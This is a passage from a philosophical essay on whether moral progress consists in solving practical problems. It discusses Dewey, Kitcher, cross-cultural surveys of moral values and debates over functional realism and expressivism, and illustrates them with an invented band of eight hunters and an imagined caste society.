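A trial can settle a question only if people have a way to judge its results. If the sister is content with the rota after a month but the elder brother is exhausted, the siblings still need to decide whether it worked. Dewey drew on three kinds of evidence, namely what people want on reflection, the claims others make on them, and what observers approve or condemn. None of these automatically overrides the others. New regrets and complaints count against a rule, but not always decisively, because some complaints are unreasonable and some regrets only show that an old habit is hard to give up.

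Critics object that this leads to a regress. If the siblings judge the rota by its consequences, they must judge those consequences by some further standard, and so on, unless there is an ultimate end they can know without testing it. Dewey agreed that every inquiry has to take some values for granted. At some point, he wrote, judgement comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear." He denied only that any value must always be taken for granted. While working out the rota, the siblings take for granted that their mother's safety matters. They could later question how much it matters, perhaps after she complains that they no longer let her go out alone.

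This seems a fair account of how people proceed, though it does not guarantee that they will do well. Three siblings who shared a bad value could run careful trials for years without finding anything wrong. Dewey's main safeguard was to bring more people into the inquiry. He thought that people in authority easily come to believe that whatever they want is right, and that they seldom know what others need, so moral insight has to come from the demands of people in every part of society.

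It also explains why Dewey could speak of true value judgements without being a realist. According to Welchman's *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010), Dewey held that such judgements are assertions that can be true or false in a pragmatic sense, but he did not infer that they describe specifically moral facts or properties. "We ought to take turns" can turn out mistaken in roughly the way a bad plan can.

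### Kitcher's account of what morality is for

Dewey's method applies to any problem, but Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks that morality began with one particular problem. He set out his view, pragmatic naturalism, in *The Ethical Project* and summarized the argument in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher 2012).

Kitcher begins with psychological altruism. An animal is altruistic in this sense if it adjusts its wishes, feelings and intentions to those it perceives in another, and does not do so in the hope of later getting what it originally wanted. For example, an ape that would eat all the fruit if it were alone might want a companion to have some when one is there. Kitcher argues that altruism toward offspring could have extended to other relatives and then to unrelated animals, because weak animals needed allies to survive. These dispositions allowed chimpanzees, bonobos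 and our ancestors to live in mixed groups.

But their altruism was limited. An animal might ignore a companion that belonged to another faction, or forget it when there was something good to eat. Kitcher calls these cases altruism failures. They led to fights, after which the animals had to spend a long time grooming and reassuring one another to restore peace. A group that lives like this can hold together, but it is tense and cannot grow very large.

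Kitcher thinks human beings learned to prevent some of these fights by acquiring a capacity for normative guidance, which at first was only the ability to tell oneself "Don't do that!" before doing something likely to cause trouble. The motive at this stage was fear. More successful groups later also drew on other emotions, including pride, solidarity and awe of unseen beings who might be watching. Kitcher sees no need to single out one of these motives as truly moral, and he thinks a conscience made of many parts is more reliable because one can work when another fails. The earliest rules probably required people to share and forbade them to start violence.

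Different groups tried different rules. Kitcher calls these attempts "experiments of living," a phrase he borrows from John Stuart Mill, and he thinks rules spread when the groups that lived by them did well. Solving one problem also created others. Kitcher suggests that a rule for sharing implies that it is good for everyone to have enough, which gives people a reason to produce more. They may then divide up the work, store food for hard times and trade with neighboring bands. To trade safely, they have to extend some of their protections to outsiders, at least for a while. Once people specialize, the group also has reason to encourage industry and courage, and people come to think that a good life includes developing their talents and contributing something, as well as having enough to eat.

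Kitcher uses this account to show how morality could have developed without revelation or a special faculty for perceiving moral facts. He doesn't claim to know that it happened this way. Whether the evidence supports even the outline of the account is a separate question.

In Kitcher's terms, morality's original function was to remedy altruism failures, and it later acquired the function of making more kinds of life possible. These functions can conflict, much as making journeys faster can conflict with making them safer. A society that gives its most talented members every chance to flourish may neglect what everybody else needs. Kitcher calls this functional conflict, and he does not think describing the functions can resolve it.

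This history does not fully fit Dewey's pattern of inquiry. Kitcher imagines the members of small bands discussing their rules together. In Mantzavinos's (2012) *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, a fictional student offers a fictional Kitcher an alternative based on Friedrich Hayek's theory of cultural evolution. People may have copied others who were doing well, and groups with better rules may have outgrown their rivals, without anyone deliberating about norms. If so, the rules solved a problem that nobody had inquired into. Kitcher himself says that the first people to live by such rules felt the tension but could not identify its source.

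The alternative is less damaging to the problem-solving view than it may seem, because a thing can have a function that its users never had in mind. The siblings' grandparents, for example, may never have asked what the custom about daughters was for. But the alternative does suggest that a theory of the function of moral rules does not by itself explain what people aim at when they inquire. Kitcher connects the two by proposing that inquirers look for the most urgent difficulties in the practice they have inherited and consider what would overcome them.

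### An illustration: eight hunters

This example uses invented numbers. Eight hunters live together, and each makes a kill on one day in four, independently of the others. A kill can feed all eight for a day, and the meat does not keep.

A hunter who eats only what he kills has no meat on 75% of days. If all eight hunters share, they go without only when all eight fail on the same day, which has a probability of 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Over a year, each hunter's days without meat fall from about 274 to about 37. The group still makes two kills a day on average, but meat that one hunter could not finish now feeds the others instead of going bad.

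Now one hunter starts staying in camp. The other seven all fail on about 13% of days, so he has meat almost as often as before and does none of the work. But everybody can reason this way, and if four of the eight stay behind, the group has no meat on about 32% of days.

The hunters might respond with a rule that anyone who comes back with nothing ten days in a row loses his share. But a hunter who goes out every day and does his best still has about a 6% chance of failing ten days in a row. With eight such hunters, there is about a 37% chance that at least one catches nothing in a given ten-day period, so the rule would regularly punish people for bad luck. If the hunters extend the limit to twenty days, that chance falls to between 2% and 3%, but someone who never hunts can then eat what the others catch for nearly three weeks.

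They could instead go out in pairs, so that each can vouch for the other. But if a pair does no better than a single hunter, the group makes only four attempts a day and again goes without on about 32% of days, so each solution has raised a new question.

| Step | What is a matter of fact | What needs a judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone | Each hunter has no meat on 75% of days | This is bad enough to need a remedy |
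| Sharing every kill | The group has no meat on about 10% of days | Regular meals matter more than keeping one's own kill |
| One hunter stays in camp | The figure rises to about 13% | He is taking unfair advantage of the others |
| Excluding anyone who fails for ten days | In about 37% of such periods the rule catches someone who hunted every day | Excluding him is worse than feeding a shirker, or it is not |

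The value judgements in the first two rows are easy to miss because nobody in the band would dispute them. Kitcher says that where functions do not conflict, factual information can show people how to fulfil them better. That seems right, but the facts are enough only because everyone already wants to eat.

A small change to the example can create a disagreement. Suppose one hunter is twice as good as the others and makes a kill every second day. Sharing still helps him, because he has no meat on about 7% of days instead of 50%. But he makes about 22% of the group's kills and gets an eighth of the meat. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the others owe him a larger portion. The word "free-riding", which is usually used to describe this problem, also goes beyond the facts, since a man who stays in camp to look after everyone's children may be contributing as much as anybody.

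In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the student complains that function is a "crypto-normative" notion, meaning that it brings in a value judgement while appearing only to describe. The complaint is partly justified. The claim that people should keep using a rule to reduce conflict is different in kind from the factual claim that the rule exists because it reduced conflict. Kitcher responds to people who reject morality altogether by reminding them that it let human beings escape the tense and limited life of their ancestors, and by asking what they would put in its place. That is a good question, but it appeals to something the critic is supposed to care about.

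### Why Kitcher puts progress before truth

Kitcher thinks that people should first work out what progress is and then use it to define moral truth. This reverses the explanation that seems natural, that the hunters made progress by realizing they were wrong to believe that a man may keep his whole kill.

Kitcher's argument is mainly historical. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow, and we can trace how the X-rays led him to believe in them. Kitcher finds nothing similar in the history of morality. He asks how a reformer such as John Woolman, an early Quaker opponent of slavery, could have perceived a moral fact that thousands of people around him missed, though they were doing the same things every day.

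Kitcher makes a similar point about theories on which moral truth depends on minds. Suppose an act is wrong if it arouses a certain feeling. A reformer has the feeling, but his neighbours have different ones, and nothing in the feelings themselves shows which are moral. Or suppose an act is wrong if it fails some test of reasoning. A reformer who applies the test will know that nearly everyone else judges the case differently, which gives him grounds to wonder whether the test is good and whether he has applied it properly. Kitcher thinks that in either case the reformer would be unreasonable to trust his own verdict before discussing it with other people. He also holds that a notion of truth is useless without some explanation of how people find out what is true.

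This argument is strong against the idea that moral reformers suddenly perceive a fact that others miss, but weaker against realism in general. A realist can say that people approach independent moral truths slowly and through conversation, and that such a truth may exist even if we can't trace how one man came to see it. Kitcher can fairly ask what the independent truth adds to that explanation, which is the question Harman and Mackie raised.

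If progress is not the accumulation of truths, Kitcher needs another account of it, and he takes his model from technology. A new lamp is an improvement if it does what people want from a lamp better than the old one did. Transport has improved because people can reach more places, faster and more easily, and because better road surfaces, signals and driver training have dealt with many of the problems that motor vehicles created. These improvements count as progress even if there is no ideal transport system that engineers are approaching. Kitcher calls this progress *from* rather than progress *to*. Similarly, moral progress consists in fulfilling the functions of morality more thoroughly and efficiently.

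Kitcher can then define moral truth in terms of progress. The prescription "Do not start violence" has a descriptive counterpart, "It is wrong to start violence." On his definition, that statement is true if the prescription entered people's moral code through a progressive change and would stay there through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. Kitcher quotes William James's remark that truth "happens to an idea." Because a rule must survive progressive changes in particular, an unjust custom would not become true merely by lasting thousands of years while nobody could challenge it.

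The series has no end, so nobody can ever verify that a moral statement is true. Calling one true is partly making a forecast. Kitcher is most confident about the vague generalisations that parents teach, such as that it is right to tell the truth, and he expects even these to have exceptions. He also allows that some moral questions have no true answer. Two traditions might each go on making progress for ever, one accepting a statement and the other rejecting it, because they settled a functional conflict differently. In that case neither the statement nor its denial is true.

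The definition has trouble with good solutions to temporary problems. If the hunters learn to dry meat, they may no longer need to share each day's kill, and giving up the rule could be progress. "It is wrong to keep the day's kill to oneself" would then not be true, and apparently never was, even though the rule was excellent at the time. Kitcher could reply that the lasting truth is more specific, perhaps that it is wrong to keep a kill when others are hungry and have no other food. This reply is plausible, but it means that a rule may need much rewriting before it can be a candidate for truth.

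Kitcher has since changed the theory. According to one of the principles Kellogg lists from Kitcher's 2021 book *Moral Progress*, a change is progressive if it would be retained in an indefinitely continuing series of justified resolutions. A resolution is justified if the people affected would endorse it in a suitably informed and sympathetic conversation. Permanence, which used to define truth, is now part of the definition of progress, and hypothetical agreement has taken over much of the role of the original function. The general idea is the same, however. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* (2021), Julia Hermann reports that he regards morality as an open-ended "social technology" and still rejects the view that progress consists in discovering mind-independent moral truths.

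### Roth on resolving problems

Amanda Roth defends an account closer to Dewey's in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012). As the title suggests, she thinks people make ethical progress when they resolve the problems that their existing values and practices have run into.

A Deweyan account differs from Kitcher's original theory mainly in what makes something a problem. Kitcher identifies problems by reference to the functions of morality as a whole, the most basic of which comes from the distant past. On a Deweyan account, the problem is whatever has gone wrong for the people who now have to deal with it. If the hunters are quarrelling over the ten-day rule, a follower of Kitcher would ask whether the rule helps to remedy altruism failures or has become one itself. A follower of Dewey would start from the quarrel and be open to finding that it was about something else, such as who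 gets the credit for a kill.

The Deweyan account has the advantage of not depending on prehistory. If archaeologists showed that the first moral rules were about avoiding disease, Kitcher would have to reconsider his account of their original function, while Roth could leave her view largely unchanged. Her account also applies easily to one person who changes her mind about how to live, a case that a theory about the functions of group rules has trouble explaining. And it does not need a definition of moral truth, because people can tell that they have overcome a difficulty without knowing whether their solution will last forever.

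But Kitcher's fixed point is useful when people stop complaining for the wrong reasons. Suppose an excluded hunter accepts his hunger as his fate, and the quarrel ends. Kitcher can immediately say that an altruism failure remains, because the others are still ignoring an evident need. A defender of a Deweyan account has to explain why the problem has not been resolved, presumably by arguing that the band has misdescribed it. *Trust the Process* describes Rahel Jaeggi's theory as treating moral progress as learning from experience. Jaeggi also has to distinguish real learning from getting used to things.

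### Discovering a solution

If the hunters work out that they should share, an anti-realist can say they have discovered something, as long as it is clear what. *Ethics reconstructed*, a chapter on Dewey, discusses the plumb line, a weight on a string that builders use to check whether a wall is upright. Descartes had used it as an image of reason, which was supposed to bring our judgements into line with an order God had already laid down. On Dewey's view, people made such tools because they needed them, and improved them according to how well they worked.

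Someone invented the plumb line to help build walls, but the inventor had no say in whether it would work. A weighted string hangs vertically whatever builders believe about it, and wind easily moves a string without a weight. The inventor therefore discovered a fact about the world, that a weighted string can show builders whether a wall is vertical.

The hunters' discovery is similar. If eight people with their rate of success share, they will go without meat on about 10% of days, even if all of them believe that sharing brings bad luck. They can be wrong about this, and they can learn it from a neighbouring band that has already tried sharing. The problem-solving view does not also require a fact that they ought to share, one that existed before they had the problem and that they have now detected. This is why Kitcher can hold that human beings made morality up without concluding that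 any morality is as good as any other.

There may also be more than one good design. A band that learned to dry its meat could get through bad days without sharing every kill, and another might get through them by trading. Two bands with different rules need not disagree about any fact, just as a builder who uses a spirit level does not think plumb lines are a mistake.

Comparing moral rules to tools is less helpful for understanding whose purposes the rules serve. A builder chooses a plumb line for her own purposes and can put it down when she likes, but a moral rule also applies to people who did not choose it and may not share its purpose, such as the unlucky hunter who loses his share after ten bad days. Even if the rule does keep the other seven hard at work, he could accept this and still object to it.

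## Do moralities solve recurring problems, and are the solutions moral facts?

The eight hunters are invented, so they can't show that real moral codes solve real problems. If the problem-solving view is right, people who have never met but face the same problems should approve of roughly the same ways of dealing with them. We can check this against the several hundred societies that anthropologists have described.

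### Sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In some games one player's gain is another's loss, while in others everyone can gain if they find a way to cooperate. Curry and colleagues think morality is a collection of solutions, some inherited and some invented, to problems of the second kind.

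They list seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because they can help two rivals who want the same thing avoid a costly fight. Each rival displays his strength, partly by being brave, and the weaker one gives way by deferring.

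The theory predicts that people will regard all seven as morally good wherever they arise. To test this, Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had drawn the sample at random from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year.

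The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two thought relevant. Their initial agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources. The three then discussed the cases they had coded differently until they agreed on all of them.

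Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

Curry and colleagues did not find all seven values everywhere. The average was 4.4 per society, and they found approval of dividing disputed resources in only 15% of societies. Gaps in the record probably explain some of this, because they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs to read. They also counted a division of resources only if it settled or prevented a dispute. The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for sharing, but the coders left it out because they often couldn't tell whether people were supposed to share with relatives, neighbours or everyone. The eight hunters' rule about meat might not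 have counted.

### Two hundred and fifty-six societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed English words and phrases for each of the seven values, such as "cousinly" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, then used a computer to count how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics.

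The researchers checked the method against paragraphs from the original 60 that human readers had already coded. It correctly predicted whether a value was present about 80% of the time. This figure overstates how well the method detected values, because most paragraphs did not express any given value. For example, readers had found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs used for the comparison. The word count picked out 110 of these, along with 469 others where readers had found none.

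| Value | 60 societies, coded by readers | Same 60, predicted from words | 196 other societies, predicted from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The figures for bravery are not strictly comparable, because the word lists covered generosity as well. The method also clearly overestimates how widespread most of the other values are. Alfano and colleagues argue that the overestimate is probably similar in both groups of societies, because moral words were about equally common in each. If so, the seven values are roughly as widespread in the 196 new societies as in the first 60.

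That is a reasonable inference about how often ethnographers discuss these subjects. But counting words doesn't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad", so the larger study does not replicate the smaller one's most striking result. When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. Pashtun adults in one study encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting or to brave, aggressive masculinity, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases show values competing with one another. This seems right for the thefts, which people admired for their daring, but less obviously right for the !Kung, who seem not to have had the ideal of aggressive masculinity at all.

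### Approval and function

Even if people nearly everywhere approve of these seven behaviours, that would not show that moral codes exist *because* they help people cooperate. Researchers would also need evidence that groups with a rule cooperate better than similar groups without it, and that this is why the rule lasted. Curry and colleagues leave much of this for later work. They propose, for instance, comparing a society's values with its size, its reliance on trade and how often it goes to war.

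The wording of the ethnographies may also have made disapproval hard to find. The coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Words like "loyalty" and "theft" already imply approval or disapproval, and a writer who thought a certain kind of taking was acceptable might not have called it theft.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers took their categories from the theory they were testing. They looked for seven kinds of cooperation and found them, but they did not count the other things that the same societies thought right or wrong. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 2019 study, pointed out that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and about how to treat the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the example of the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they think has caused people to starve.

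Curry and colleagues replied that corpses can spread disease, that many sexual rules protect partnerships for raising children, and that people may treat cows as members of the family or as symbols of their group. Any of these explanations might be correct, but if a cow can count as a relative under the theory, few cases could refute it. They accept that nobody yet knows whether the theory can explain all of morality, and they name honesty, chastity and hospitality among the things it has yet to explain.

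One way to avoid the problem is to derive the categories from the evidence. Feder (2025) tried this in *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*, with lists of acts that people in traditional societies expected the gods to punish. Feder doubts that the leading theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West.

David Wong, another commentator on the 2019 study, agrees that cooperation is a core function of morality but thinks there is at least one more. In his view, moral ideals also help people order their conflicting motives and decide what kind of life is worth living. Confucians, for example, value rituals of greeting and mourning partly because they express respect and partly because they are beautiful. If Wong is right, the surveys support the claim that moralities solve recurring problems, but not the claim that all of these are problems of cooperation.

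### Moral thinking as imagined bargaining

The surveys concern what societies approve of, not how an individual reaches a judgement. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* that moral thinking approximates the agreement rational people would reach by bargaining with one another. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* that the best way to make a decision that affects other people would be to have everyone negotiate under ideal conditions.

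Nobody has time to negotiate every decision, so people use shortcuts. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and attention. Instead of holding a family meeting each time their mother has to see the dentist, the siblings can follow a rule, such as taking turns, or work out which choice would be best for everybody. Philosophers associate judging by rules with deontology and judging by results with consequentialism, and they usually treat these as rivals. On this theory, both are low-effort ways of estimating what people would agree to. The siblings might still negotiate when a decision is bigger or less familiar, such as whether to sell their mother's house.

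This resembles Lenman's view that moral inquiry seeks terms people can justify to one another, but it is a psychological theory, so it could correctly describe how people think even if some of them ought to think differently.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, tested one of its predictions. If rules are a way of saving effort, people should be readier to think past them when a mistake would be more serious. They gave people two moral dilemmas and varied the stakes. The higher the stakes, the more people used a more effortful method instead of following a general rule.

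The result fits the theory, but it would also fit many others. If thinking takes effort, people have reason to do more of it when more is at stake, whatever they are trying to work out. Some of the commentaries printed in June 2026 by the journal that published the theory raise this kind of difficulty. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with global consequentialism, which judges everything, including rules and motives, by its results. A psychologist could treat everyday rules as shortcuts to the best results just as easily as shortcuts to agreement.

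Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory can't easily explain many ordinary judgements, including those about animals and people not yet born. Neither group can bargain, nor could the siblings' mother if she had severe dementia. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, think the theory starts too late, because people need to find reliable partners before they can make agreements with them. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) challenges the idea of resource-rationality more directly, arguing that people's choice among ways of making moral judgements does not depend only on how much thinking they can do. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and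 they revise parts of it.

Even people who can bargain may disagree about which agreement is fair. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The harder-working player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought an equal split was fairer. The eight hunters would have the same dispute if one of them were twice as good as the rest. We can know that both sides want an agreement without knowing which one they should reach.

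### What do we know about how morality began?

Kitcher's theory depends more than these do on the distant past, because he says morality's original function was to remedy altruism failures. Some of the background to his account is fairly well supported. Some great apes seem to have basic altruistic abilities. Living foragers have norms of the kind he describes, although the evidence is uneven. According to a survey of ten foraging societies that Curry and colleagues cite, all ten favoured helping relatives, but there was evidence in only five that people condemned cheating.

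The rest is a possible history, because nobody recorded the first rules and conversations about sharing leave no physical evidence. Kitcher supposes that the ethical project began when people acquired full language, at least 50,000 years ago, but he describes his dates as speculative.

Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, think this is much too late. They argue that human beings could not have survived long enough to reach Kitcher's starting point unless they already had norms, and they give three main reasons:

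- **Child care.** Human children depend on adults for many years, and mothers may have another child long before the last one can feed itself. Groups that shared the work could free mothers to forage and give adults time to teach, but people had to be able to count on one another.
- **Language.** Signals are useful only if they are usually true, and it is often tempting to lie. Early speakers therefore needed a norm of telling the truth before they could develop a full language.
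- **Tools.** Someone who spends the day improving an axe or teaching others to make one is not finding food. Unless other people feed the teacher, a good idea may die out with the family that had it. Braddock and Rosenberg suggest that a lack of suitable norms helps explain why it took about a million years to get from the hand axe to an axe with a handle.

They also date trade between unrelated people to at least 120,000 years ago, and trade requires some expectation that the other side will keep its word.

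Trade with strangers is better evidence that early humans had rules than shared child care or teaching is. Braddock and Rosenberg mention that tamarins, dogs and dolphins also share the care of their young. These animals presumably do so without rules, so shared child care does not prove that early humans had any. People might also have taught their relatives out of affection, which is less likely to explain trade with strangers.

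Kitcher could accept an earlier date without changing much else. He could also say that a band that lets its best toolmaker go hungry shows an altruism failure, but this would stretch the term. Clavien, in *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, doubts that the term best describes even the original problem. She thinks that if early humans needed to live peacefully in larger groups, it may be enough to say that they needed more complex forms of mutually beneficial cooperation.

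Clavien finds Kitcher's account plausible, but she agrees with Patricia Churchland that there are many competing evolutionary explanations and no way to rule any of them out completely. Herbert Gintis offers another in his comment on the 2019 study. He argues that once people had lethal weapons, any man could kill any other who was asleep, so the strongest could no longer rule by force and had to persuade. If he is right, controlling bullies was as basic a problem as sharing food.

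All of these accounts could be partly right. The problem-solving view would still have the support it needs, because each account describes norms as a response to some difficulty of living together. The evidence does not support giving one of these difficulties special authority because it came first.

### The realist interpretation

Long before the eight hunters thought of sharing, it was true that sharing would leave them without meat far less often. A realist may ask why this ordinary fact is not itself the moral fact that they ought to share.

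In *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, Rottschaefer (2012) concludes that Kitcher is already committed to moral properties that exist before moral rules, even though Kitcher rejects such properties. Rottschaefer reads Kitcher roughly as saying that people needed food and protection from violence before they had any rules about them, that the rules were a response to these needs, and that whether a rule succeeds does not depend on whether anybody believes it does.

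Rottschaefer calls these properties moral affordances. An affordance is a feature of a situation that gives a creature an opportunity to act, as a low branch gives a child an opportunity to climb. A hurt child gives a passer-by an opportunity to help, and compassion is a way of noticing that opportunity. Helping the child creates something of moral value. Such values are relative to the kind of creature involved, since what harms a human may not harm a fish, but they do not depend on anyone's approval.

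Rottschaefer supports this with research on how children learn right from wrong. Suppose a girl, Sonia, hits her baby brother. Her mother could punish her, show displeasure, or point out that the baby is hurt. Psychologists have found that pointing out the harm is the most effective way to get children to adopt a norm as their own, although occasional firmness also helps. Rottschaefer infers that the harm itself, and not just the mother's disapproval, helps to cause Sonia's moral belief. This would answer Harman, who thought that upbringing explains moral beliefs without any need to invoke moral facts.

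The research seems to show that Sonia is responding to something real. But anti-realists accept that the baby was hurt and deny only that there is a further, mind-independent fact that hurting him is wrong. The experiments do not distinguish such a fact from the harm. Rottschaefer's general theory has a similar gap. He explains moral capacities by how they benefited the creatures that had them, then adds that where the effects belong to the moral realm, doing better means doing better *morally*. An anti-realist will want to know what justifies that last step.

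Other realists try to justify it by saying what morality is for. David Copp's society-centred theory, for example, holds roughly that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the moral code that would best enable the society to meet its needs. Curry and colleagues argue similarly in their reply to critics, citing Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser. They say that moral judgements seem to concern an objective reality because cooperation is an objective reality, in that some things promote it and others don't, whether we like it or not.

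Facts of this kind would pass Tropman's test for objectivity. What a society needs depends partly on its members' minds, but not only on their attitudes towards the rule in question, since a whole society could approve of a rule that was ruining it.

### What should people count as a problem?

Anti-realists can accept all these facts and still deny that they settle moral questions. The hunter who loses his share after ten unlucky days could agree that the rule helps the band eat better and still think the rule wrongs him. If "wrong" meant "bad for the band's food supply", he would be contradicting himself.

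Braddock and Rosenberg compare Kitcher's first rules to the advice that you ought to use a Phillips screwdriver for a Phillips screw. This advice follows from the facts only for someone who wants to drive the screw. Similarly, people ought to share if they want to prevent altruism failures, but it still makes sense to ask whether preventing altruism failures is morally good. G. E. Moore made this style of argument famous.

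Realists have a good answer to Moore's open question argument when it is taken as a point about words. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. They may likewise discover that wrongness is the property of undermining cooperation. Realists can also point out that doctors discover facts about which treatments restore health, and nobody rejects realism about medicine because a patient could ask whether health is worth having.

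But chemists could identify water by examining the stuff in rivers and lakes. To identify the function of morality, people have to choose among several things that moral codes do, some of them unattractive. For instance, Curry and colleagues suggest that arranged marriages can reduce conflict over partners, which might explain why some people think it honourable to punish a couple who elope. They are explaining this attitude, not defending it. But if settling conflicts were enough to make a rule right, punishing the couple would be right wherever it settled conflicts.

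A functional realist would reply that there are better ways to prevent such conflicts. That is surely true, at least if the problem includes what happens to the couple. But the elders might have described the problem as young people refusing to obey. Copp's definition has the same difficulty with the word "needs", since a society may be stable and well fed because it ignores what some of its members need.

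This objection shows that functional realists need an argument for choosing one function over another, and that this argument will itself be partly moral, though it does not prove functional realism false. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because patients and doctors usually agree on what counts as being ill.

### How much separates the two sides?

Functional realism is a form of reductive realism, the view that people could also describe moral properties in non-moral terms. Reductive realism faces a charge of relativism. Suppose one band uses "wrong" for whatever breaks the peace, and another uses it for whatever leaves somebody hungry. If the way people use a word fixes which property it refers to, then when a rule keeps the peace by starving someone, the second band could truly call it wrong and the first could truly deny that it is, and they would not really disagree.

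Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer this charge by borrowing from their opponents. He starts with the version that looks most relativist, on which calling something wrong ascribes to it the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. This view seems to conflict with several ordinary beliefs, such as that people can be mistaken about what is wrong and that an act would still be wrong even if they thought otherwise.

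Quasi-realists can already deal with such thoughts. On one version of their view, someone who says "I could be mistaken about whether lying is wrong" expresses approval of being willing to revise her disapproval in response to new information. Streumer points out that a reductive realist can instead say that the sentence ascribes a property to lying, namely that the speaker approves of being willing to revise her disapproval of it. The realist can treat the other ordinary thoughts similarly.

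To explain disagreement, Streumer suggests that the relevant attitudes are those of the person assessing a claim, not necessarily those of the person who made it. Suppose Fred disapproves of lying and Susan does not. Fred will count his judgement as true and Susan's as false, and she will do the opposite. Neither can say that both judgements are true without having incompatible attitudes.

Streumer then imagines two communities that are exactly alike, except that expressivism is true of one and this kind of realism is true of the other. Their members approve of the same things, accept the same moral sentences and call the same ones true. Someone living in one of these communities would apparently have no way to tell which it was. If asked whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it, people in both would say no and mention something like the damage that lying does to trust. Asking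 the local philosophers would not help either, because they would be as divided as real ones. Streumer suggests that the difference may not be philosophically important, and that perhaps it should be left to linguists.

Streumer's argument about the two views he compares is strong, but it applies less directly to functional realism. He thinks other reductive realists can borrow from quasi-realism too, but his two communities match so closely because the realist in his example defines wrongness by people's attitudes. A functional realist defines it by what rules do. If a band still approved of a rule that damaged cooperation, even after full reflection, the functional realist would have to say the band was mistaken. An expressivist could say so too, but only as a moral judgement of her own.

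The gap between the two views narrows if the functional realist decides which function matters by asking what people care about on reflection, because attitudes then help to determine the answer on both views. It would also narrow if everyone's attitudes already favoured cooperation. Neither case would satisfy robust realists, who think that moral properties can't be reduced to descriptive ones. They would say that both of Streumer's communities lack a moral truth that does not vary with the perspective from which people assess it.

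The choice between functional realism and expressivism may make little practical difference to the unlucky hunter. A functional realist would ask him to show that the ten-day rule fails to do what moral rules are for, while an expressivist would ask him to give the others reasons to oppose it. In both cases he would probably begin by arguing that his hunger is part of the problem the rule is meant to solve.

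## What makes a solution morally better and not merely effective?

The unlucky hunter can argue that his hunger is part of the problem, but the problem-solving view has more trouble with a society where the people who lose out have learned not to make that argument.

Suppose a valley has two castes. The upper caste owns the fields, and the lower caste clears the drains, digs the graves and eats what the others leave. For a century this led to riots and burnt barns, until upper-caste elders opened schools for lower-caste children. The teachers tell the children that they owe their low birth to wrongs in an earlier life, that decent people accept their station, and that complaining will make the next life worse. Two generations later nobody riots. Men who would once have guarded the barns now farm, the harvests are larger, and people in the lower caste are proud of their patience.

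Real caste orders have seldom worked so smoothly, and many people at the bottom have objected, but the imaginary valley isolates the difficulty. If the problem was open conflict, the elders have solved it. Their method resembles the one Kitcher thinks started morality, since people in the valley now restrain themselves by following rules they have internalized. Most readers will think the valley's morality has got worse, and a defender of the problem-solving view has to explain why.

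We also can't safely assume that early moral codes were different in kind. Thomas (2014) points out in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors* that many Native American societies were roughly egalitarian at first contact with Europeans, but that many others were highly stratified and excluded whole classes of adults from discussions about rules. Dividing people into ranks is one way to guide their behaviour by norms, and it can reduce altruism failures without being right by any later standard.

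### Avoiding trouble and responding to others

Kitcher would not count the valley's schools as progress. In *The Ethical Project* he argues that rule by a repressive elite treats only the symptoms of altruism failures (the quarrels and the effort of settling them), not the failures themselves. The elders have likewise dealt with the riots but not the grievances behind them.

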